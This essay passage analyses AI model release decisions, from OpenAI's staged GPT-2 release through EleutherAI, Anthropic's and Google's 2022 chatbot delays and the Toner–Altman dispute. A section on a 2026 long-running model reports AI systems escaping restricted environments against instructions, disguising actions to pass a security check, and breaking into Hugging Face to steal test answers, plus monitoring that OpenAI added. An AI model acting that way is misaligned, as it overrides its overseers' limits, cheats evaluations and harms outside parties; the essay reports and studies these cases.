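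These accusations are too broad, since OpenAI promised tests both before and after release. Chaudhry's warning is harder to dismiss. If a developer learns from deployment what its tests missed, somebody outside the tests has already encountered the problem. That is acceptable when the problem is a rude answer, but it would not be if the model had helped somebody make a weapon.

Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that releasing the models of early 2025 was, with proper precautions, helpful on balance, but he defended the caution over GPT-2. Critics had wanted OpenAI to publish the full weights immediately, when nobody understood what the effect would be. The effect turned out to be small, and he thought the concerns looked silly only in hindsight. He concluded that iterative deployment can be great if a developer also uses it to work out when to stop.

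He added that a developer can be much bolder with a closed model, because it has better options if something goes wrong. He blurred this distinction a little when he wrote that OpenAI had tested GPT-2's effects while it could still turn the model off. OpenAI could only hold back the next size.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to show why a harmless outcome does not settle the dispute. Ex ante, it pays to withhold a model for a time if

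(chance of harm) × (size of harm) × (share of the harm that delay averts) > cost of delay

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that releasing a model immediately has a 5% chance of causing $200 million of harm. Waiting six months would give people time to prepare and avert half of that harm, but it would cost users and the developer $2 million in lost benefits.

0.05 × $200 million × 0.5 = $5 million

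The delay saves an expected $5 million and costs $2 million, so the developer should wait. But in 95 cases out of 100, no harm would have occurred anyway, and the delay will look like a waste.

Suppose that 100 developers face the same decision. If they all wait, the delay costs them $200 million in total. About five of the models would have caused harm, totaling $1 billion, and waiting prevents half of it. The policy therefore saves $500 million at a cost of $200 million, even though about 95 of the developers gain nothing by waiting. Someone who knows the result of one of those 95 cases can easily call the decision foolish, which is the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

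The answer changes if one of the numbers does:

| Invented case | Chance of harm | Share averted | Expected saving | Cost of delay | Worth waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | 5% | 50% | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Easy to copy | 5% | 10% | $1 million | $2 million | No |
| Harm less likely | 1% | 50% | $1 million | $2 million | No |

(The size of the harm is $200 million in every row.)

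In the "easy to copy" case, other groups soon publish an equivalent model. People who want to misuse such a model can use theirs, so the developer's delay prevents little harm. With a 5% chance of harm, waiting is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a fifth of the harm.

Replication was a weakness of the GPT-2 policy. Shevlane estimated that the policy kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months. Whether that was long enough depends on whether anyone used the time to prepare a defence. If nobody did, the delay would mostly have postponed the harm.

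In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, to take rivals' releases into account. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk. Under the new version, it might release even a model of "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. There is some justification for this, since withholding a model prevents little harm when a similar one is already available. But each company can then cite another's release to justify its own, and the first to publish a dangerous model loosens the rule for the others.

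The calculation is also relevant to Brundage's worry about the burden of proof. In the "hard to copy" case, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above 2%, so a demand for overwhelming evidence would lead to the wrong decision. For a much larger harm, an even smaller chance would justify waiting. People can abuse this reasoning by imagining a big enough disaster to justify any delay, so Clark's complaint about unsupported claims applies. People who propose a delay should be able to say where their numbers come from, even rough ones.

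OpenAI's belief in continuous progress mainly affects how much a developer loses by delaying a release. If a developer learns from real use of one model how to make the next one safe, it also loses those lessons by waiting. A staged release reduces this loss because the smaller versions provide some of the lessons early. It works best when small models are a good guide to larger ones, as they should be if progress is continuous. OpenAI's new view therefore supports its 2019 staged release more than it undermines it.

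### The long-running model of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a case that the company took as support for iterative deployment. It involved an internal model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access, and the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught.

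Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. On one task, staff told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for a public submission. In another case, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security check.

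OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the steps of a task together, because they can be harmful in combination even if each one looks acceptable. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and in the several weeks before the report it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

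OpenAI had designed the safeguards around these incidents, so passing the replay gives little assurance about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that developers also need limited use, monitoring and the ability to pause. The case shows that use can reveal what tests miss. However, OpenAI could act on what it learned only because it had been cautious beforehand. It had given few people access, was monitoring their use, and could cut them off. If it had published the weights, it might have learned the same things but been unable to pause anything.

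The case supports both learning from deployment and being cautious before it. OpenAI's approach was closer to the staged release of GPT-2 than to the launch of ChatGPT. Better preparation might also have caught some of the failures earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss what a model does over a long one, and a developer can run longer tests before giving anyone access.

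Even limited access had effects outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public submission, but other benchmark participants had already seen the model's method, and several used it to set new records. This leak did no damage, although a different one could have.

Testing can also be dangerous. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a locked-down test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that several experts argued the models appeared to have reached "critical" risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had pledged to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

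Tyler Johnson, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, thought the models crossed the framework's threshold on a plain reading, but he admitted that the wording left room for dispute about how serious the exploited flaws had to be. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the threshold applied, but promised a technical report after a review. Mowshowitz had wanted developers to use deployment to find out when to stop. In this case OpenAI had written down a stopping point in advance, but outsiders still could not tell whether the models had reached it.

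By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was describing progress in a way that fit poorly with the 2025 statement. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expected the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", called for "extreme caution", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He did not predict a single AGI moment, so this is not quite a return to the view that OpenAI had given up, but Trager expected iterative deployment to work badly when jumps are large.

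Pachocki also reported that OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the reasoning its models write out as they work, and that its evaluations indicate this monitoring is becoming less dependable. A developer that cannot tell why a model behaved well in use learns less about how the next one will behave.

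## Connor Leahy and other outsiders who changed their view of GPT-2's release

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 depended on people OpenAI did not control. Some wrote essays for or against it, and others trained similar models and had to decide whether to publish them. Connor Leahy's decisions are the easiest to follow because he explained them in writing. As a student in Munich, he made a copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but then kept it private. He later led a group that published larger models, then founded a company that kept its models private by default.

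### The 2019 exchange in The Gradient

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that most academics who study language processing had reacted badly, accusing OpenAI of seeking publicity and saying the model was nothing special.

The online magazine The Gradient then published an essay on each side. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) divided dangerous technologies into destructive and deceptive ones. A destructive technology such as a nuclear weapon kills people whether or not they know about it, so society has to restrict access. A deceptive technology such as Photoshop loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang counted GPT-2 as deceptive,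 so he wanted as many people as possible to know about it.

Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too weak to be directly useful to a criminal. In OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He worried that other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy, which would make it harder for researchers to check and build on each other's work.

Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that people rely on text far more than on pictures. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking public support. Someone had already done this with comments in favour of ending US net neutrality rules, but the fakes were easy to spot because they all used nearly the same wording. A model like GPT-2 could word each one differently.

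The two disagreed mainly about whether awareness protects people. It probably helps against a fake article, since a suspicious reader can look for a second source. It helps much less against fake commenters, because a reader may know that machines wrote many of the comments on a forum and still be unable to tell which. Zelikman considered the possible remedies and disliked them all. Checking every user's identity would end anonymity, for example, and trusting only people one knows would create echo chambers.

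Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less about what OpenAI should do than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zhang could accept a short delay if OpenAI named a release date. Zelikman wanted OpenAI to lend the model to some non-profit institutions under contract, and expected somebody to publish a copy within months anyway. OpenAI's approach fell somewhere between the two proposals, though it never committed to a date.

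The small amount of harm that Clark found in 2024 supports Zhang's conclusion, but it doesn't show that awareness protected people. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, as Zhang had also argued.

Each essay contains a small revision. Zelikman wrote that he had always leaned towards release and that GPT-2 had challenged this, partly because he was thinking about later systems. He called GPT-2 a "good toy example" on which to work out rules before the stakes rose. Zhang had linked to the wrong page of unselected GPT-2 samples, and he corrected the text after Alec Radford, one of the model's developers, pointed out the mistake. The right samples were much closer to the stories OpenAI had picked to showcase, which weakened Zhang's complaint about cherry-picking, but he kept his conclusion.

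### GROVER and the argument from detection

Rowan Zellers, the lead developer of GROVER, had a more practical objection to OpenAI's policy. GROVER wrote fake news, and his team had also adapted it to recognise fake news. A model that has learned which words a generator tends to choose can more readily detect those choices in a text. Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers who had never studied a large generator would have no defence when an adversary built one.

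Zellers thought his detector was good enough to make a public release safe. He held back the largest version mainly because some colleagues considered such models dangerous and he didn't want to annoy them. Researchers could email him to ask for it, and he would look up their names on Google before sharing it.

Detection is a good reason to give a model to researchers but a weaker reason to give it to everybody, because someone who wants to spread fake news can run each article through a public detector and use only those that pass. Shevlane also suggested that an attacker might be able to recover the generator from the published detector.

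A detector has to be extremely accurate to be useful on a large website. Suppose that machines wrote 10,000 of a site's million posts, and that the detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind. It catches 9,500 of the fakes, but also flags 5% of the 990,000 human posts:

0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500

Real people would then have written about 84% of the flagged posts. With 99.9% accuracy, the detector would wrongly flag only 990 posts, or about 9% of all those it flagged. OpenAI's own detector was about 95% accurate, well short of the 99.9% OpenAI thought necessary.

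Zellers's team published the largest GROVER in September 2019, arguing that the marginal risk was low because several months had passed and other developers had released similar models. They did not base the decision on the original argument that release would help detection, but others did. Gokaslan and Cohen (2019), in *OpenGPT-2*, cited the GROVER paper when they published their copy of GPT-2, and Salesforce said that releasing CTRL would help researchers counter misuse. By 2021, Leahy's group was making the best-known defence of open language models. The group asked for access so that researchers could study how the models work, and did not mention detectors.

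### Leahy's plan to publish, and the week in which he dropped it

Leahy announced on 6 June 2019 that he had replicated the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had never worked with this type of model. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on the project, and used free computing from Google that he told Shevlane was worth about $43,000. He had already published a smaller version, which was still slightly larger than any model OpenAI had released by then.

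Leahy gave his reasons in a separate 11,000-word essay, arguing in part that the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He told Shevlane that he had also assumed OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed, and that he had been attracted by its air of danger: "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" This directly supports Clark's suspicion that OpenAI's caution provoked people into copying GPT-2, at least in one case. But Leahy had more or less given up for lack of computing power when Google offered him more, so the caution alone would not have produced the copy.

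Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published the essay, and had a call the next day with Clark, Radford and another of GPT-2's developers. Clark told him more about how people might misuse the model, citing examples such as Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy came to think release was more harmful than he had believed, but he still planned to go ahead.

He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris didn't think publishing this model would do much damage, but he argued that far more dangerous systems would come later, and that their developers would need to be able to take their time without rivals rushing them. In his view, OpenAI's staged release was an early attempt to make this kind of caution normal, and Leahy would be undermining it. Leahy told Shevlane that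 this argument changed his mind immediately.

On 13 June, Leahy announced that he would not publish. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that he still stood by most of his first essay but had changed his mind about how publishing would affect other researchers' behaviour. He wrote that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. He argued that they should respect a colleague who delays a release out of caution, even if the fear turns out to be wrong.

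Such norms matter because any one group can overrule all the others by publishing. Suppose that ten groups each have a copy of a model that is in fact too dangerous to release, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If every group follows its own judgment and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A group can avoid it by taking into account that others with the same model have held back, as Leahy did.

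### The weakness of Leahy's copy

Leahy's copy turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. In *Addendum*, posted the same day as his decision, he compared the two on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The scores are perplexities, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
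| LAMBADA (the last word of a long passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (a standard collection of English text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

According to Zelikman, the best LAMBADA score before GPT-2 was 99, so Leahy's copy was worse on that test than models that already existed. Leahy thought it was less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He wrote that he had made several beginner's mistakes in testing it and had announced it too quickly because he "got cold feet".

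This makes his decision harder to interpret, since he was giving up very little. One LessWrong commenter suggested that the failed copy must have been embarrassing, and that an essay about responsibility let Leahy be part of history anyway. The forum member who had started the discussion replied that Leahy had not given in after an hour with friendly, high-status people from OpenAI, as he might have if he only wanted their approval. That is some evidence against the commenter's explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. Leahy agreed that withholding the model was symbolic, but he also thought his copy could save someone computing power in building a better one, so publishing it might still have had some effect.

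Leahy's decision to withhold his model did not stop others. Two months later, Gokaslan and Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published OpenGPT-2, which was nearly as good as the original. They had emailed some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice and received no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team. Google gave them free computing, as it had given Leahy, but asked them to publish quietly because it did not want more press like his. But a senior member of OpenAI's staff told Shevlane that Nvidia kept its own, larger model private to avoid bad publicity.

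### EleutherAI's case for publishing

In July 2020, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as an online chat group for people who wanted to copy GPT-3, which OpenAI was offering only through its API. EleutherAI published GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion weights, in March 2021; GPT-J, with 6 billion, that June; and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Each was the largest public model of its kind at the time.

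While EleutherAI was still working on its copy of GPT-3, Leahy told VentureBeat (*Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*) that convincing machine-made text would keep getting cheaper whatever the group did, but that it could change whether academics were able to study the models. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which InfoQ (2021) attributed to Leahy, developed this into three arguments.

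The first was that safety researchers need large models. To find out how a model works, they have to examine its weights, and some abilities appear only in larger models. EleutherAI thought that the first AI to transform the world might be little more than a scaled-up GPT-3, so it was important to study such models before they became dangerous. It also reasoned that since GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, publishing a similar model would not cause one either.

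The second argument was that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed everyone that the method worked. Companies in several countries were already building similar models. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of users to cause more than 99% of the harm, and those users could get their own model.

Third, EleutherAI thought restricting models did not make people less vulnerable to manipulation online. Troll farms were already cheap, and disinformation was already spreading on social media. Like Zhang two years earlier, EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop.

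The argument from research is the strongest because outsiders could check the results. In a 2022 interview, Leahy said that GPT-J had supported some of his favourite studies of how models store knowledge, and that the safety group Redwood Research had used GPT-Neo. GPT-3's record is weaker evidence because nobody could download the model.

EleutherAI gave no data for either of its 99% figures. It also argued that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, almost anyone could, although Leahy's first attempt at GPT-2 had shown how easily a capable person can get it wrong. Many people who couldn't train a model can adapt a published one. In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on millions of posts from a 4chan board known for extremism, then let the resulting model post there without telling the other users. The episode shows that an individual could easily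 put an EleutherAI model to offensive use, but it doesn't refute the claim that a few dangerous actors do most of the harm.

Leahy's position had changed since 2019, when he asked researchers to respect a developer that held back out of caution. Now OpenAI was holding back GPT-3, and Leahy was leading an effort to copy it. EleutherAI wrote that restricting models to a paid API had many of the hallmarks of "security theatre", because it let companies appear responsible while giving up very little. The two positions are consistent if caution deserves respect only while it achieves something, and EleutherAI thought it had stopped doing so once the GPT-3 paper was published. But OpenAI presumably disagreed, and a norm of respecting other developers' caution has little effect if people follow it only when they already agree.

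EleutherAI did keep one limit that fits Shlegeris's argument. It said it would not publish a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. Leahy said in 2022 that the group had also kept at least two discoveries to itself. One of them, which it later published, was that models solve problems better when prompted to work through the steps.

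### Conjecture and the campaign against superintelligence

Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety research company, in March 2022. It would not publish its models by default, though it might make exceptions after consulting outside safety researchers. Leahy denied that this meant he had turned against open models. He wrote that EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything, and that it had released particular models for specific reasons.

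The default had changed. EleutherAI also decided case by case, but it was an open community of volunteers where secrets were hard to keep. Conjecture's staff expected their safety research to turn up ways of making models more capable, and nobody can take back an idea once it is out. Leahy compared the policy to wearing a seatbelt. He also wanted employees to be able to suggest secrecy without damaging their careers, which is close to what he had asked of the whole field in 2019.

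Conjecture planned to sell products, so secrecy may also have suited it commercially. The risk of accidentally improving models is still a real reason for secrecy, and Leahy also criticised organisations he did not run. He said in 2022 that some newer open-source groups, including offshoots of EleutherAI, did believe in publishing everything, and that what they were making was not a good idea.

In the same interview, Leahy said that publishing GPT-J might have been a mistake, although he didn't think so. He mentioned the research it had made possible and what he had learned from building it, and accepted that a reasonable person could disagree. Here he was judging a specific release after the fact, whereas his other changes of position mostly rested on what he expected from future systems.

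Those expectations became much more pessimistic. In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues later argued in *The Compendium* that the race to build AGI could end in human extinction. In 2026 Leahy closed Conjecture and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, and he suggested on the Modern CTO Podcast that banning superintelligence outright might be the safest course.

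A ban of that kind would apply to closed models as much as open ones, so it doesn't imply that EleutherAI was wrong to publish GPT-J. In April 2026, when Leahy testified to a Canadian Senate committee about catastrophic risks, he introduced himself as, among other things, the former head of EleutherAI. EleutherAI has continued to defend its early releases. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, told US senators that its founders started it because they felt that keeping GPT-3 closed was holding back research on what such models can do and where they fail.

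## Google, Anthropic and the chatbots held back in 2022

In 2022, Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot but did not open it to the general public. The people who held back GPT-2 had worried about what strangers would do with its weights, but Google and Anthropic could have run their chatbots on their own servers and kept the weights private. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and got the attention that either company might have had. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has since called his company's hesitation a mistake. Dario Amodei admits that Anthropic lost a market by waiting, but still defends the decision.

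### Google's two regrets

Google's chatbot was LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The company announced it in 2021 and in 2022 let some members of the public try it in a few narrow demonstrations. Like ChatGPT, LaMDA used the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017.

In a December 2025 talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Brin said Google "for sure messed up" in those years. He said it had not taken the transformer seriously enough or paid for the computing power to scale it up, and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

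These are different mistakes, because a company can spend heavily on research and release nothing, or rush out a weak model that cost it little. Brin dated the underinvestment to 2017, before Google had LaMDA to release, so a bolder release policy in 2022 could not have made up for it. More money might have eased the fear a little, since a better model gives fewer dumb answers. Brin did not estimate how much each mistake had hurt Google, but he returned to the underinvestment later in the same answer and did not mention the fear again. His remarks therefore only weakly support the claim that caution alone lost Google the market.

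Brin described a fear of embarrassment. He did not mention propaganda, spam or a race between companies, though others at Google may have worried about them. Google was right that chatbots would say dumb things, but it seems to have misjudged how much people would mind. Brin told the Stanford audience that AI is still wrong often enough that users supervise it.

When a student asked how young entrepreneurs could avoid repeating earlier mistakes, Brin cited Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, which he thought he had tried to sell before it was cheap or polished enough. So in one talk he regretted launching Glass too early and holding Google's chatbot back too long. Both judgments may be correct, but they fit the results suspiciously well, since Glass flopped and ChatGPT succeeded. Neither example gives Google a rule it could have applied beforehand.

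Brin has also drawn a lesson for current work. According to a summary by TubeGraph, he told the *All-In* podcast that Google had been "too timid" with language models. He described engineers who hesitated to put AI-written code into Gemini, Google's current family of models, and said that such conservatism could not be allowed to prevail. The lesson probably does not carry over so easily, because a bad change to Gemini's code could affect everyone who uses it, whereas a silly answer from a chatbot embarrasses its maker.

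### Why Anthropic kept Claude to itself

In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic explained its delay in releasing Claude. The company had trained the first version in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. Anthropic did not want to speed up AI progress, so it seldom published research on making models more capable and tried to be careful about demonstrating what its own models could do.

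Anthropic gave up an opportunity when it held back its chatbot in 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, describes a company of roughly 50 people, about a year old, whose staff were in awe of what they had made. Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune.

On a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath, Amodei said he had feared Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Once another company released a chatbot, the race had begun anyway, so Anthropic could release its own. He thought "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay. He also acknowledged that it hurt Anthropic commercially, which NDTV summed up as the loss of the market lead.

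Both accounts date from after ChatGPT, when it was easy to see that a chatbot could start a race. But Anthropic's researchers had already warned in a 2022 paper that the pursuit of profit and prestige would push companies to deploy large models without knowing what the models could do. Anthropic's stated motive therefore fits what it wrote at the time better than OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2 fits the 2019 record.

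Amodei's "few months" is also plausible. If Anthropic could have released Claude in the summer of 2022, holding it back could have delayed a race by the three to six months until ChatGPT came out. Waiting after that, until Claude's launch in March 2023, could no longer prevent one.

It is less clear what anyone did with the extra time. Anthropic had Claude for its own research, but it could have studied the model while also selling access to it, as it does now. A product would, however, have taken up much of a small staff's attention. Other developers could hardly use the extra months to prepare, because Anthropic had not said publicly that it was holding anything back.

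### Waiting for someone else to go first

Amodei compared the 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose two labs each have a chatbot and must choose whether to release it or wait. The invented scores below show how well one lab does, and the other lab's scores follow the same pattern.

| | Its rival waits | Its rival releases |
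|---|---|---|
| The lab waits | 3 | 0 |
| The lab releases | 5 | 1 |

Releasing gives a lab a higher score whatever its rival does. The lab gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. Both labs therefore release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Amodei told Perrigo that he did not want Anthropic to be in this "impossible" position and hoped to change the conditions that created it.

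But a lab with these scores would have released Claude in 2022. Anthropic waited until another company had released a chatbot, which makes more sense if it cared more about avoiding a race than about getting a head start. If the 5 in the table becomes a 2, the lab does best by waiting if its rival waits and releasing if its rival releases. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to abandon the stag.

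The difference matters because two labs in a stag hunt can both keep waiting without being forced to, provided each trusts the other to wait. OpenAI could not respond to restraint it had not heard about, and rumours of an impressive private chatbot might have made it hurry. It may also have preferred a head start even if it had trusted the other labs to wait.

### The delay as a costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, a paper that CSET published in October 2023, addresses this problem of trust. Its authors were Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was also a member of OpenAI's board. They asked how policymakers can tell what AI companies and other governments intend, given that anyone can claim to care about safety. Part of their answer was to look for costly signals, which they defined as statements or actions that will cost the sender money, reputation or political standing if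 it fails to follow through. They described four kinds:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | From the start | Building facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing checks on an AI system |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover some of the money | Investing in models that people can interpret |

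Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted Claude's delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue it could not recover later. They thought the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible and encouraged other developers to behave responsibly. The example fits their own definition awkwardly, because Anthropic had made no public promise in 2022 that it could be punished for breaking, and the expense came from waiting rather than from backing down.

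Observers can still learn about a company's motives when it gives up money. Suppose that a delay costs $50 million in sales, and that a reputation for caution later brings in $30 million. A company that cares only about money will not delay, but one that would also pay $40 million to avoid a race will, because the delay is worth $70 million to it. An observer who sees a delay can therefore tell which kind of company it is. But if the reputation is worth $60 million, both companies will delay, and the observer learns nothing about their motives.

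Anthropic's later success makes it harder to read its 2022 delay as a sign that it cared about more than money. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win large business customers, at a time when investors valued it at $183 billion. Anthropic could hardly have counted on that in 2022, so the delay is still some evidence of other motives. A similar delay today would be weaker evidence, since everyone can now see that caution helps win customers.

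The signal also reached policymakers too late for them to learn anything from the delay while it was happening. When Anthropic described it in March 2023, Claude was already coming out. The delay could show that Anthropic had been cautious once, but it did not commit the company to doing the same again. Some people who followed Anthropic read too much into it, believing the company had a policy of never releasing a model better than the best one already public, and felt misled when it later released Claude 3 Opus.

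The paper was less flattering about OpenAI. The company had published a system card, a long account of GPT-4's risks, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had drowned out its message. ChatGPT's popularity had led competitors to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, had created a "green lane" to release products faster.

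ChatGPT's popularity started a race and changed the behaviour of Google, which had been too scared to release its own chatbot. This is better evidence for Amodei's forecast than OpenAI ever had for its predictions about GPT-2. The forecast was about Claude, but there is no obvious reason why an equally popular Claude would have alarmed Google less.

### Altman's objection and Toner's account

Sam Altman complained to Toner about the paper and described their conversation in an email to colleagues. He thought the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to Futurism, which drew on a New York Times report. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," Altman wrote. Toner defended it as an academic paper about how hard it is to understand AI developers' intentions.

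The quoted parts of the email concern the damage the paper could do to OpenAI and do not dispute its claims about ChatGPT or Claude. Altman had a reasonable point about Toner's position, since readers might take a director's criticism as inside information. But a board also has to be able to judge the company it oversees, and Toner's praise for a rival went against any interest she had in making OpenAI look good.

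The board fired Altman a few weeks after the paper appeared and soon reinstated him, while Toner lost her seat. Toner disputes the common view that the paper was a cause of the firing. On the TED AI Show in May 2024, transcribed in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said that the press had "way overplayed" it. By her account, Altman lied to other directors after the paper came out to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

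Toner had earlier denied wanting to slow OpenAI's work, Robison reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023). She gave a similar account in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted in Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. OpenAI's new board rejected the claims made by her and another former director, citing a law firm's review which found that safety concerns had not made it necessary to replace Altman.

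The firing is poor evidence about whether Anthropic was right to wait, because even on Toner's account, the board was not deciding whether to release chatbots.

### Sutskever's second thoughts about a straight shot

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, helped remove Altman and later said he regretted his part. He left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which at first planned to withhold its work for much longer than Anthropic had. Marketing AI Institute describes the plan as a "straight shot" to superintelligence, with the company working privately for years and releasing only a final, safe product.

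In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He argued that people, including most who work on AI, cannot picture a powerful AI from reading about it as they could from watching it work. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to act, rival companies would work together on safety, and developers would become "much more paranoid".

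Patel made a different argument, closer to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. He said aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. Sutskever answered that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the real choice was what to release first. He imagined a superintelligence that starts out like a bright, eager 15-year-old who knows little and has to learn each job partly by trial and error. So he accepted that a system would learn from deployment, but the change of mind he described had more to do with what people would learn from seeing the system.

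Sutskever had only partly changed his mind. When Patel asked whether a straight shot was still the plan, he said "Maybe", and he said only that his new view might affect the company's plans. He still liked the idea of staying out of the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion without deciding how it would make money, so an earlier release could also suit its finances, though Sutskever did not give that as a reason.

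Sutskever's 2025 argument counts against Anthropic's delay in one respect, because a chatbot that hardly anyone outside the company could use did little to show the public what was coming. ChatGPT did show the public, but it also started the race. A demonstration striking enough to make governments act would probably also make rivals hurry. Anthropic gave more weight in 2022 to the harm from a race, while Sutskever, speaking after the race had begun, gave more weight to public understanding.

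### Whether a lost market shows a mistake

The size of the market was not obvious beforehand, even to OpenAI. According to *Decoding Intentions*, the company meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", and its customers were already widely using the underlying model, GPT-3.5. It is therefore unfair to blame Google or Anthropic for failing to foresee ChatGPT's success.

Google's staff could see that LaMDA made mistakes, but the company feared how the public would react to them, and a larger trial would have helped it find out. Brin's regret therefore has some force even when the decision is judged by what Google could have known at the time, though a company that people trust for search results had more to lose from a foolish chatbot than a startup did. Anthropic could not have run a similar test, because it was trying to predict how rivals would respond to a release and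 could not have undone one after seeing their response.

Google later recovered from losing its lead. By February 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing a resurgence in AI at Google, which was then worth $3.9 trillion. Brin credited the recovery partly to the company's long investment in research, chips and data centres, so the underinvestment he regretted had not extended to everything Google needed.

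Anthropic lost sales by waiting, which it had at least partly expected. The lost sales would show that the decision was wrong only if they mattered more than the months it gained, or if they left a weaker company that could do less for safety later. Anthropic took the second danger seriously, arguing in *Core views on AI safety* that too much caution could leave safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the best ones. That did not happen, but Anthropic's recovery does not prove that waiting was right.

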